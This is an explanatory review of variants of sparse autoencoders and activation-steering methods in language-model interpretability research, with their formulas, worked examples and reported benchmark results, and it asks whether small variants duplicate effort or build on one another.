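# Small method variants in alignment research: duplicated effort or cumulative improvement?

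## Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and the meaning of "variant"

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it produces methods for inspecting a model or changing what it does. Once a method becomes popular, other researchers publish versions that change one part of it, such as a term in a formula or a step in the procedure, and report a better score than the original. A single idea can lead to dozens of these variants in two or three years. It matters whether they add up to a better tool or mostly repeat earlier work, because each one takes researcher time and computing power that could have gone elsewhere.

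Most of the evidence comes from two families of methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help researchers read what a language model represents internally, and steering vectors change how the model behaves while it runs. Both became popular in 2023, and researchers were still publishing new versions of both in late 2026.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector has 512 numbers in one small model that early SAE researchers used, and 1,600 in the older GPT-2-XL. These vectors are called activations. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum, as Akar (2026) explains in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. Researchers call this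 sum the residual stream. Anything they add to it at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

Reading activations directly is hard because a single neuron (one entry of the activation vector) often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. SAEs and steering vectors both rest on a related assumption, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that moving further along it means more of the concept.

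### The original sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks on two small language models. In the form that later became standard, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

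z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation and ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it. W, b, D and c are numbers that training adjusts. The function ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so many entries of z come out as exactly zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. There are usually several times as many latents as there are numbers in h. (Cunningham and colleagues used a flipped copy of W as D and had no c, which halved the memory the network needed.)

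Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a chosen constant λ. Without the penalty, the network could spread each input activation across all its latents, which would not help explain it. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

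Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents active on an input, small, and they report its average as the measure of sparsity. They cannot train on it directly because the count does not change when an activation moves slightly, which leaves the training algorithm no gradient to follow. They use the L1 penalty instead, but it pushes activations below their correct values. Suppose a latent has a direction of length one and a correct activation of a. If z is its actual activation and λ is the penalty's weight, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and several later designs began as fixes for it.

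Squared error also treats all directions alike, although a small error in a direction that the model relies on can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore splice the reconstruction into the running model and check how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the resulting score, loss recovered, in a way that amounts to this:

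loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss" here means the model's error at predicting the next token, and "with zeros" means that zeros replace the activation. Suppose a model's original loss is 2.5, zeros raise it to 10.5, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to only 2.9. The reconstruction avoids 7.6 of the 8 points of added loss, so the score is 7.6 divided by 8, or 0.95. A score of 1 would mean that the reconstruction didn't raise the loss at all. Because an SAE with more active latents (a higher L0) can reconstruct better, a fair comparison tests two SAEs at the same L0 or across a range of L0 values.

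In an early test, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to predict when the latent would fire. Latents scored well above neurons and above the directions that older statistical techniques found, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one.

### Steering vectors

Steering needs no dictionary. A researcher picks a direction v and adds it to the activation while the model generates text:

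h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The hard part is finding a good v.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got theirs from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the scaled result while the model completed other text. They called the method Activation Addition, or ActAdd. A single pair carries a lot of accidental detail, however. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair held the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. With n pairs, the formula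 is

v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the answer letter. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is also the mean activation on the positive examples minus the mean on the negative ones. Hence the usual name, difference in means. The whole method goes by contrastive activation addition, or CAA.

A vector of this kind takes less than five minutes to compute on one graphics processor and can work well. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility is willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had much less effect. The probability of the flattering answer started at 0.63 and fell slightly whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it. A large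 α also made the text worse.

### Two surges of variants

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition, and Subramani, Suresh and Peters had extracted steering vectors from a language model by a slower method. The dates since then are as follows.

- 2023: ActAdd in August; the SAE of Cunningham and colleagues in September; a second SAE study, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, on 4 October; CAA in December.
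- 2024: Gated SAEs in April, with *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024); TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in the summer; BatchTopK SAEs in December. In steering, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) in November.
- 2025: Matryoshka SAEs in March, with *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025); Matching Pursuit SAEs in June, with *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025); a method built on top of Matryoshka SAEs in December, with *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In steering, *Angular Steering* (2025) in October.
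- 2026: *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) in April; Adaptive Graph SAEs in September, with *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026). October brought two more steering methods, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), and in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which offers a one-line modification of any CAA vector.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) provide a rough count for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies published up to 12 October 2026. The design of the dictionary was the main topic of 28 studies, about a fifth: one from 2023, five from 2024, twelve from 2025 and ten from 2026. They warn against reading the yearly figures as a growth curve, since they dated each study by its latest published version. Most researchers in the sample were using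 or testing SAEs, not redesigning them. Even so, Barez and colleagues judge that new designs appear faster than anyone studies and replicates the old ones.

### What counts as a variant, and what counts as duplication

A variant is a method that changes one or a few parts of an existing method and keeps its purpose. Karvonen and colleagues sort SAE variants by the part they change. Gated SAEs change the network's structure, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs change the activation function, and Matryoshka SAEs change the loss. CAA is a variant of ActAdd because it changes the number of pairs and the positions where the vector is added. A transcoder is not a variant of an SAE under this definition, because its purpose is to predict a component's output from its input, not to reconstruct one activation.

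Some variants are refinements, which offer a real gain that holds up in independent tests and that later work can build on. Others are redundancies, which add nothing measurable to an existing method. A variant cannot be classified from the paper that introduces it, because the independent tests have not happened yet.

Complaints that researchers duplicate each other's work cover situations that should be judged differently. In some cases, two methods are mathematically equivalent. For example, when the two halves of a Gated SAE's encoder share their weights, the encoder computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* noted this before the JumpReLU SAE had a paper of its own, as does a recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). But the two designs are trained differently, and training determines which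 dictionary they learn. The newer training procedure could therefore still be better, even though the encoder is not new.

Independent replication, by contrast, is healthy. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. studied different models and published within weeks of each other, and both found latents that people could interpret. Li et al. independently developed a method closely related to ActAdd in 2023, as Turner et al. acknowledge, and also used a difference in means. In each case, the second group's similar work gave researchers a reason to trust the first group's results.

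The remaining case is true redundancy, where a different method brings no measurable gain. A user then faces a choice like Akar's in 2026. After three years of new steering methods, Akar kept a CAA-style difference in means because published comparisons conflicted and no alternative was clearly better for the purpose. Akar's work is a single bachelor's thesis, so it is weak evidence about the whole field. A method with no measurable gain may also be a real improvement that is smaller than the noise in the score.

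### Scores, outcomes and the dispute

Much therefore depends on what researchers measure. A proxy metric is a score that stands in for usefulness, such as reconstruction error at a given L0. A task outcome is performance on something a user wants done, such as detecting harmful intent in a prompt. A good proxy score does not guarantee a good task outcome. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1. It could assign a separate latent to every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

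Steering scores have a similar weakness, because a method can improve the target behaviour while making something else worse. When Turner and colleagues used ActAdd to make the language model OPT less toxic, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and its answers became somewhat less relevant. This is a clear success if toxicity is the only measure, but it is harder to say whether a user would want the steered model.

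One argument for small variants is that their gains can compound. Ten successive changes that each cut an error by 5 per cent would together cut it by about 40 per cent. SAE designs do build on one another. For example, Matryoshka SAEs keep the selection rule of BatchTopK SAEs, which is a looser version of the TopK rule.

Sceptics can also point to the effect of picking the best of several noisy scores. Suppose ten variants are equally good and researchers give each one a single noisy score. On average, the top score will be about one and a half standard deviations of the noise above the mean, by luck alone. If researchers publish that variant and the next group repeats the process from there, the literature will contain a series of reported improvements even though no variant is better than the original method.

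According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), SAE designers compare small changes on proxy metrics, and each group starts from the last winner. Chanin writes that if the metrics rank the SAEs correctly, the gains accumulate and the tool improves. If the metrics are too noisy for that, researchers spend their effort on changes that only appear to help, and they overlook some that really do. Proof that the scores are noisy would therefore undercut the claims made for many variants, but it would not show that those variants are worthless.

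## What each sparse autoencoder variant changed and what its authors reported

The five best-known SAE variants are the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The people who proposed each variant also ran its first tests. Mostly they trained SAEs at several sparsity levels, plotted reconstruction fidelity against L0, and checked whether the new design had higher fidelity than the old one at the same L0.

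The encoder first computes the pre-activations, u = Wh + b, with one number per latent. The original SAE's activation function then keeps every positive one.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE was designed to fix shrinkage. The L1 penalty lowers an activation by λ/2, so when λ = 1, a latent that should have an activation of 1 gets only 0.5. The squared error and penalty then total 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 for the correct activation, so training favors the wrong value. This doesn't improve sparsity, because the latent is active either way.

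*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* traces the fault to one number that does two jobs. Whether z is above zero decides if the latent takes part in the reconstruction, and the size of z decides how much it contributes. The L1 penalty is useful for choosing latents but distorts their sizes. A Gated SAE computes the choice and the size separately:

g = 1 if W₁h + b₁ > 0, otherwise 0

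s = ReLU(W₂h + b₂)

z = g × s

The penalty applies only to the gate. Because g jumps from 0 to 1, it provides no gradient for training, so the penalty acts on ReLU(W₁h + b₁) instead. A further loss term measures how well these ReLU values reconstruct h through a frozen copy of the decoder. This trains the gate to open for latents that help reconstruct h, and freezing the copy keeps the penalty from distorting the dictionary. To save parameters, each row of W₂ is a positive multiple of the matching row of W₁.

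The extra term means a training step takes up to 1.5 times as much compute, so the researchers gave the ReLU baseline 50 per cent more latents to make the comparison fair. They tested both designs on a one-layer model called GELU-1L, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs outperformed the baseline at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual-stream and feed-forward sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they matched the baseline's fidelity with about half as many active latents.

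In one closely matched pair from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE recovered 97.14 per cent of the loss with 12.3 active latents per token, and a ReLU SAE recovered 97.15 per cent with 27.8. Run-to-run variation looks too small to explain the difference in active latents. Three Gated SAEs with the same listed settings at that layer had between 28.0 and 29.3 active latents per token and recovered between 98.53 and 98.62 per cent of the loss.

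Other pairs are harder to interpret. At layer 6, the Gated SAE had 4.3 active latents against the baseline's 25.4, at just under 98 per cent. Some of that roughly sixfold gap probably reflects a badly trained baseline, since only 39 per cent of the baseline's latents still fired at all, compared with 98 per cent of the Gated SAE's.

Removing shrinkage explained only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain over the ReLU SAE. The researchers took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained, so the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions. In another check, they replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm that picked the latents for each input. The best Gated dictionary was then only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary. This suggests that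 much of the advantage comes from how the encoder picks latents, and less from the dictionary itself.

They also tested whether the latents were easier for people to understand. Raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from judged 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than the baseline's, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least as interpretable as the baseline's, but could not conclude that they were more so. Halving L0 therefore brought no clear gain in interpretability, which is the purpose of an SAE.

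### TopK SAEs

The Gated SAE still controls sparsity indirectly, through λ. A researcher who wants 50 active latents has to try several values and see what comes out. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their design, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed for other uses in 2013, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

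z = TopK(u)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The choice of k fixes L0, and without a penalty nothing shrinks the activations.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also wanted very large dictionaries, which are prone to dead latents. A dead latent has stopped firing, so it receives no gradient and cannot recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their experiments. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. Neither change depends on the TopK function, so comparing a full TopK recipe with an older SAE tests several changes at once.

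"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" ran its main comparisons on GPT-2 small and models from the GPT-4 family. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated. TopK's reconstructions damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than ReLU's or Gated's when spliced into the model. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

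To test for shrinkage, they held the set of active latents fixed and re-optimised only their activation values. Activations rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but not in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs. This is consistent with the rescaling experiment on Gated SAEs, which a different group ran on a different model, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the early variants did more than repair shrinkage.

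Gao and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust high loss-recovered scores. Their largest SAE scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4, but when its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power. The percentage overstates the quality of the reconstructions because the baseline, replacing activations with zeros, does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of it. The same caution applies to the 97 per cent scores from Gemma-7B.

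Gao and colleagues also offered some evidence on interpretability, using an automatic procedure that described each latent by the short token patterns that made it fire. At similar L0, descriptions of TopK latents identified over 1.5 times as large a share of the true firings as descriptions of ReLU latents did, with slightly more false alarms. However, the procedure can express only simple patterns. Gao and colleagues said explicitly that better reconstruction was not the goal in itself.

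With a fixed k, a full stop and a rare technical term get the same number of latents, which the researchers called "likely suboptimal". The SAEs also became tuned to the k used in training, and reconstruction got substantially worse when they raised k well above that value at test time.

### JumpReLU SAEs

JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a toy example to show a problem with a plain ReLU. In the example, a latent's pre-activation is around 2 when its concept is present. When the concept is absent, the pre-activation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because other concepts' directions overlap with the latent's. A ReLU with a cut-off at 0 fires on half the inputs without the concept. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces this to about 16 per cent, but a ReLU subtracts the cut-off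 from the pre-activation, so an activation that should be 2 becomes 1.

The JumpReLU function removes this conflict. It sets everything up to a threshold θ to zero and leaves larger values alone:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0

With θ = 1, the false alarms fall to the same 16 per cent and the 2 stays a 2. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold and penalised the number of active latents directly:

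loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is that number. On any single input this loss gives θ no gradient, but the average over many inputs changes smoothly, since a small rise in θ switches off the activations that lay just above it. Its slope is

(B − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) measures how common pre-activations close to the threshold are, and B is the reconstruction error that the latent saves on those borderline inputs. If borderline activations save less error than the penalty λ, training raises the threshold. If they save more, it lowers the threshold. The method estimates this slope from the inputs that fall in a narrow window around θ, a technique known as a straight-through estimator.

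The tests used Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs trained at three depths on the residual stream and on the attention and feed-forward outputs. At any given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed more faithfully than Gated and at least as faithfully as TopK, often slightly more so. It also took less compute to train, because it needs neither a sorting step nor an extra loss term. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the result a "mild improvement" on existing methods. Six of the seven authors had worked on the Gated SAE, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

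Interpretability again stayed about the same. Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing the design, and gave all three designs similar scores. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote a description of each latent and then predicted its activations. JumpReLU did slightly better than Gated on this test. Results varied much more among latents of one design than between designs.

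JumpReLU and TopK SAEs did worse than Gated SAEs on one measure. They had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary, so the practical harm is probably small. The larger concerns, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised themselves, were that the published results came from a single model and that nobody knew how well the scores tracked usefulness in later tasks.

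### BatchTopK SAEs

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept TopK's direct control over sparsity but dropped its fixed number of active latents per token. During training, the SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, so the average L0 is still k, but individual inputs can use more or fewer latents. Whether a latent fires on an input then depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, they therefore replaced the batch rule with a single threshold, set to the smallest activation that survived in a batch, averaged over many batches.

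In this SAE, some inputs activated one latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of every text, which carries little information, activated very few.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their BatchTopK design with TopK and JumpReLU at average L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small it also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level, with lower reconstruction error and less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every level, but did less damage to predictions only at an L0 of 16.

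This result does not clearly reverse the earlier ranking. The researchers trained the JumpReLU baseline with three penalty settings per model, chosen to match the target L0, and one setting for the width of the window around the threshold. They trained every SAE on 1 billion tokens, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used 8 billion, and JumpReLU may need longer training because it has to learn its thresholds. However, Bussmann and colleagues pointed out that the JumpReLU study had directly compared some SAEs with quite different sparsity. They did not test interpretability, but assumed that their method's latents would be about as interpretable as those of TopK because the designs are so similar.

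The clearest practical advantage is that the user sets the average L0 and gets it, without a search over penalties. Even here JumpReLU has an answer. An appendix to *Jumping Ahead* replaces its penalty with one on the distance from a target:

λ(‖z‖₀ / target − 1)²

SAEs trained with this penalty ended close to their target L0, with similar fidelity. But the penalty controls sparsity less reliably than a hard rule does. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same penalty with a target of 256 while adding noise to the pre-activations. L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and exceeded the target by 30 per cent at another. TopK and BatchTopK kept their sparsity throughout. Few users would add that much noise, so the test is better evidence that drift is possible than that it is common.

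### How close these four designs are

To illustrate the selection rules, suppose there are two inputs and four latents, with k = 2. Input A has pre-activations (3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2) and input B has (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The last column gives the total squared error on both inputs, assuming for simplicity that all eight values are correct and the four directions are at right angles.

| Rule | Kept for input A | Kept for input B | Squared error |
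|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.4 | 2.39 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.8 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

A plain ReLU would keep all eight activations because all are positive. TopK has to discard the 1.5 from input A while it keeps the 0.4 from input B. BatchTopK also keeps four activations, but it picks the four largest across both inputs. A threshold of 0.8 picks the same four, as would any threshold from 0.4 up to just below 0.9.

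The numbers match partly because a BatchTopK SAE, once trained, is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats both designs as state of the art and describes converting a BatchTopK SAE to a JumpReLU SAE as a routine step.

A few lines of algebra connect the Gated SAE to the same function. Because the two halves of its encoder share their weights, each latent has W₂h = ρW₁h for some positive number ρ. The gate opens when W₁h + b₁ > 0. Multiplying by ρ and adding b₂ − ρb₁ to both sides turns this into

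W₂h + b₂ > b₂ − ρb₁

The left side is the latent's size before the ReLU. The gate therefore opens when that size exceeds the threshold θ = b₂ − ρb₁, which is the JumpReLU rule. With ρ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₁ = −0.8, the threshold is 0.8, as in the example.

*AbsTopK* (2025) puts ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK into one mathematical family. Each solves the problem of finding a non-negative z close to the pre-activation u while keeping some measure of density low. In the simplest version, the SAE minimises

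½(z − u)² + λR(z)

If R is the size of z, the solution is u − λ for any u above λ and zero otherwise, which is a ReLU with a shifted cut-off. This rule causes shrinkage because it subtracts λ from every latent that stays active. If R is 1 for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one, keeping u adds a penalty of λ, and setting it to zero adds an error of u²/2. The SAE then keeps u unchanged whenever u is greater than √(2λ), which is JumpReLU. Allowing at most k active latents gives TopK. On this view, the later rules all change ReLU in the same way, by choosing latents without shrinking them, and differ only in how they set the limit.

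Some of that idea's benefit is available without a new SAE. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then adding a threshold or a TopK rule sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. The Gated team also acknowledged that pruning weak activations might have closed part of the gap between their method and the baseline.

The designs still differ in how they are trained. A Gated SAE learns its gate from an L1 penalty and a frozen decoder, while JumpReLU learns its thresholds from inputs that fall close to them. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty and instead limit how many latents can be active. The best evidence that training matters comes from Glen Taggart's ProLU SAE of 2024, which used the JumpReLU activation function before *Jumping Ahead* but trained the threshold with a different approximate gradient. Gao and colleagues found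 that ProLU reconstructed less well than TopK or Gated. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the same function with their own method, it matched or beat both. Designs with the same formula can therefore perform differently, and it would have been wrong to dismiss JumpReLU as a duplicate of ProLU.

Because these variants are so similar, they also explored only a small part of the possible designs. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs all treat each token's activation as independent of those before it. Changing the selection rule does not remove this assumption. In the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation, and activations became more complex as the text went on.

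### Matryoshka SAEs

The earlier variants were all designed to reconstruct better with fewer active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses a problem that this goal makes worse, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for female names and words, and another for the name "Lily". An input with "Lily" should activate both. But if the "Lily" latent's direction also contains the general "female" direction, that latent alone is enough, and L0 falls by one without making the reconstruction worse. The general latent then stops firing on "Lily". Someone who relied on it to find every mention of a woman would miss some, and would be unlikely to notice. The problem tends to be worse in larger dictionaries, because they have room for more specific latents.

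A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like the Russian dolls it takes its name from. If D₁..ₘ and z₁..ₘ are the first m directions and activations, the main part of the loss is

Σₘ ‖h − (D₁..ₘ z₁..ₘ + c)‖²

The sum runs over a few chosen dictionary sizes, which were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in the main experiment. The first 2,048 latents are therefore trained to reconstruct the activation on their own. If the general "female" latent is among them, it must still activate on "Lily", because the specialist latent for that name comes later in the list and isn't in the smallest dictionary. With only one size in the sum, the design is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

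The researchers compared Matryoshka with six other designs on Gemma 2 2B, using tests from SAEBench. They measured absorption by counting how often a latent that should fire on every word with a given first letter stayed silent and a more specific latent fired instead. At an L0 of 40, the rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK spread the same information over three. But Matryoshka's reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70 per cent compared with 72 for BatchTopK. At higher L0 values, the two designs damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount.

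This variant did slightly worse by the standard of the earlier papers. The loss of fidelity is expected, because absorption helps an autoencoder score well on both fidelity and sparsity. This also casts some doubt on the earlier gains, since part of them could have come from more absorption.

Absorption is a proxy metric, and first letters are a narrow test. A second test is closer to something a user might want. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender were correlated, then removed the latents that encoded gender. The better an SAE isolates gender, the more accurately the classifier should recognise professions afterwards. Matryoshka beat all six rivals on this test and on a related one. A language model could describe its latents about as easily as those of BatchTopK.

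However, Matryoshka showed no clear gain over ReLU, TopK, Gated or a further variant called P-annealing on a small model trained only on chess, and it did slightly worse at high L0. The researchers gave these results less weight because the model is so much smaller than the ones people want to understand. That is reasonable, but it was the only trained model in their study for which they knew in advance which features mattered, in this case features of the chess board. Matryoshka also took about 50 per cent longer to train.

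More nesting reduces absorption but does more damage to predictions. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, or used three nested dictionaries instead of five, the SAE damaged predictions less but showed more absorption. Using ten dictionaries reduced absorption slightly compared with five but made predictions and automated interpretability clearly worse. The right amount of nesting therefore depends on whether the work needs exact reconstruction or reliable general latents.

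### How far the original tests reach

Each of these studies is evidence that a new design beat certain alternatives on certain proxy metrics, under conditions that its authors chose and that varied a good deal between studies.

| Variant | Rivals in the main tests | Language models | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ReLU | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 131,072 on Gemma-7B (ReLU: 196,608) |
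| TopK | ReLU, ProLU, Gated | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 family | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| JumpReLU | Gated, TopK | Gemma 2 9B | about 131,000 |
| BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | 3,072 to 24,576 |
| Matryoshka | ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, P-annealing | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 |

The findings that Gated beat ReLU, JumpReLU beat Gated and BatchTopK beat JumpReLU don't establish an overall ranking. They come from different models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, and a design that wins in one setting can lose in another, as JumpReLU and BatchTopK did. Gated and TopK, for example, are hard to rank. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the studies differ in how they matched dictionary sizes, which fidelity score they used and how they dealt with dead latents.

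Authors know their own method best and usually tune it most. Neel Nanda was an author of the Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, so the four studies are not four independent judgements. Shared authorship can also make baselines more faithful, since the same people know how to train the older designs.

The best-supported of the reported improvements is the gain over the ReLU SAE, which was large and which the Gated team and OpenAI found separately, using different methods on different models. The differences among the designs that replaced ReLU were small and sometimes changed sign. When researchers asked people to judge the latents, they found no clear difference. The original tests therefore give good reason to think that the field improved on the ReLU SAE in 2024, but much weaker reason to think that each later selection rule brought a further improvement.

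The argument that gains compound remains largely untested. Gated SAEs and end-to-end training, which optimises the model's predictions instead of the reconstruction, were each reported to roughly halve L0, the number of active latents, against a ReLU baseline. If the gains multiplied, an SAE combining both would need only about a quarter of the active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study that had combined the two designs or compared them under matched conditions.

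## What the steering-vector variants change

Steering variants differ from one another in more ways than SAE variants, which mostly change the rule for selecting which latents stay active. A researcher has to find a direction, choose where in the model to apply it, and decide what operation to use and how strongly to apply it. Some newer methods also train the intervention on the model's output, or train a second network to produce the intervention.

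### Ways to find a direction

ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts:

v = h(p⁺) − h(p⁻)

Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt so both have the same number of tokens, then subtract position by position. This gives a short sequence of vectors, which they add to the user's prompt starting at a chosen position. CAA adds a single vector at every position after the user's prompt.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced a recipe called Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT. It puts each text into a template that asks the model to consider, say, how truthful the text is, and records the activation at the last token. It then pairs up the texts, takes the difference within each pair and scales it to length one. The vector is

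v = first principal component of the scaled differences

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, usually found with principal component analysis (PCA). For behaviours such as honesty, where each pair has a known positive and negative side, LAT also flips the sign of every second difference. For concepts, LAT can use random, unlabelled pairs, which CAA does not allow. LAT then uses labels only at the end, to decide which way the vector should point.

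Another source of directions is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a concept is present:

p(concept | h) = σ(w · h), with v = w

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w, and the researcher then uses them as the steering vector.

There are many more recipes of this sort. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists nine, including three kinds of probe and the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. Four of the nine were already in *Representation Engineering*. Researchers can also build v from an SAE, as v = Dz, where D is the decoder and z weights a few chosen latents. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, offers a new way to choose latents, based on which ones would bring the model's firing rates closer to those on a target set of texts. The resulting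 vector still enters the model as αv.

### When the recipes disagree and when they agree

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, the first tracking how long a text is and the second how polite it is. A researcher collects four pairs of texts, each with one polite text and one rude one.

| Pair | Polite text | Rude text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
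| 2 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (−3, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (−3, 1) |

The polite text is longer in two pairs and shorter in the other two, so length cancels out in the average. Difference in means gives (0, 1), which is pure politeness.

LAT flips every second difference, which gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1). All four have the same length, so scaling them does not change the answer. Their squared first coordinates add up to 36 and their squared second coordinates to 4, so they vary most along (1, 0). LAT therefore returns this direction, which represents text length. It is at right angles to the vector from difference in means, although both methods used the same eight activations.

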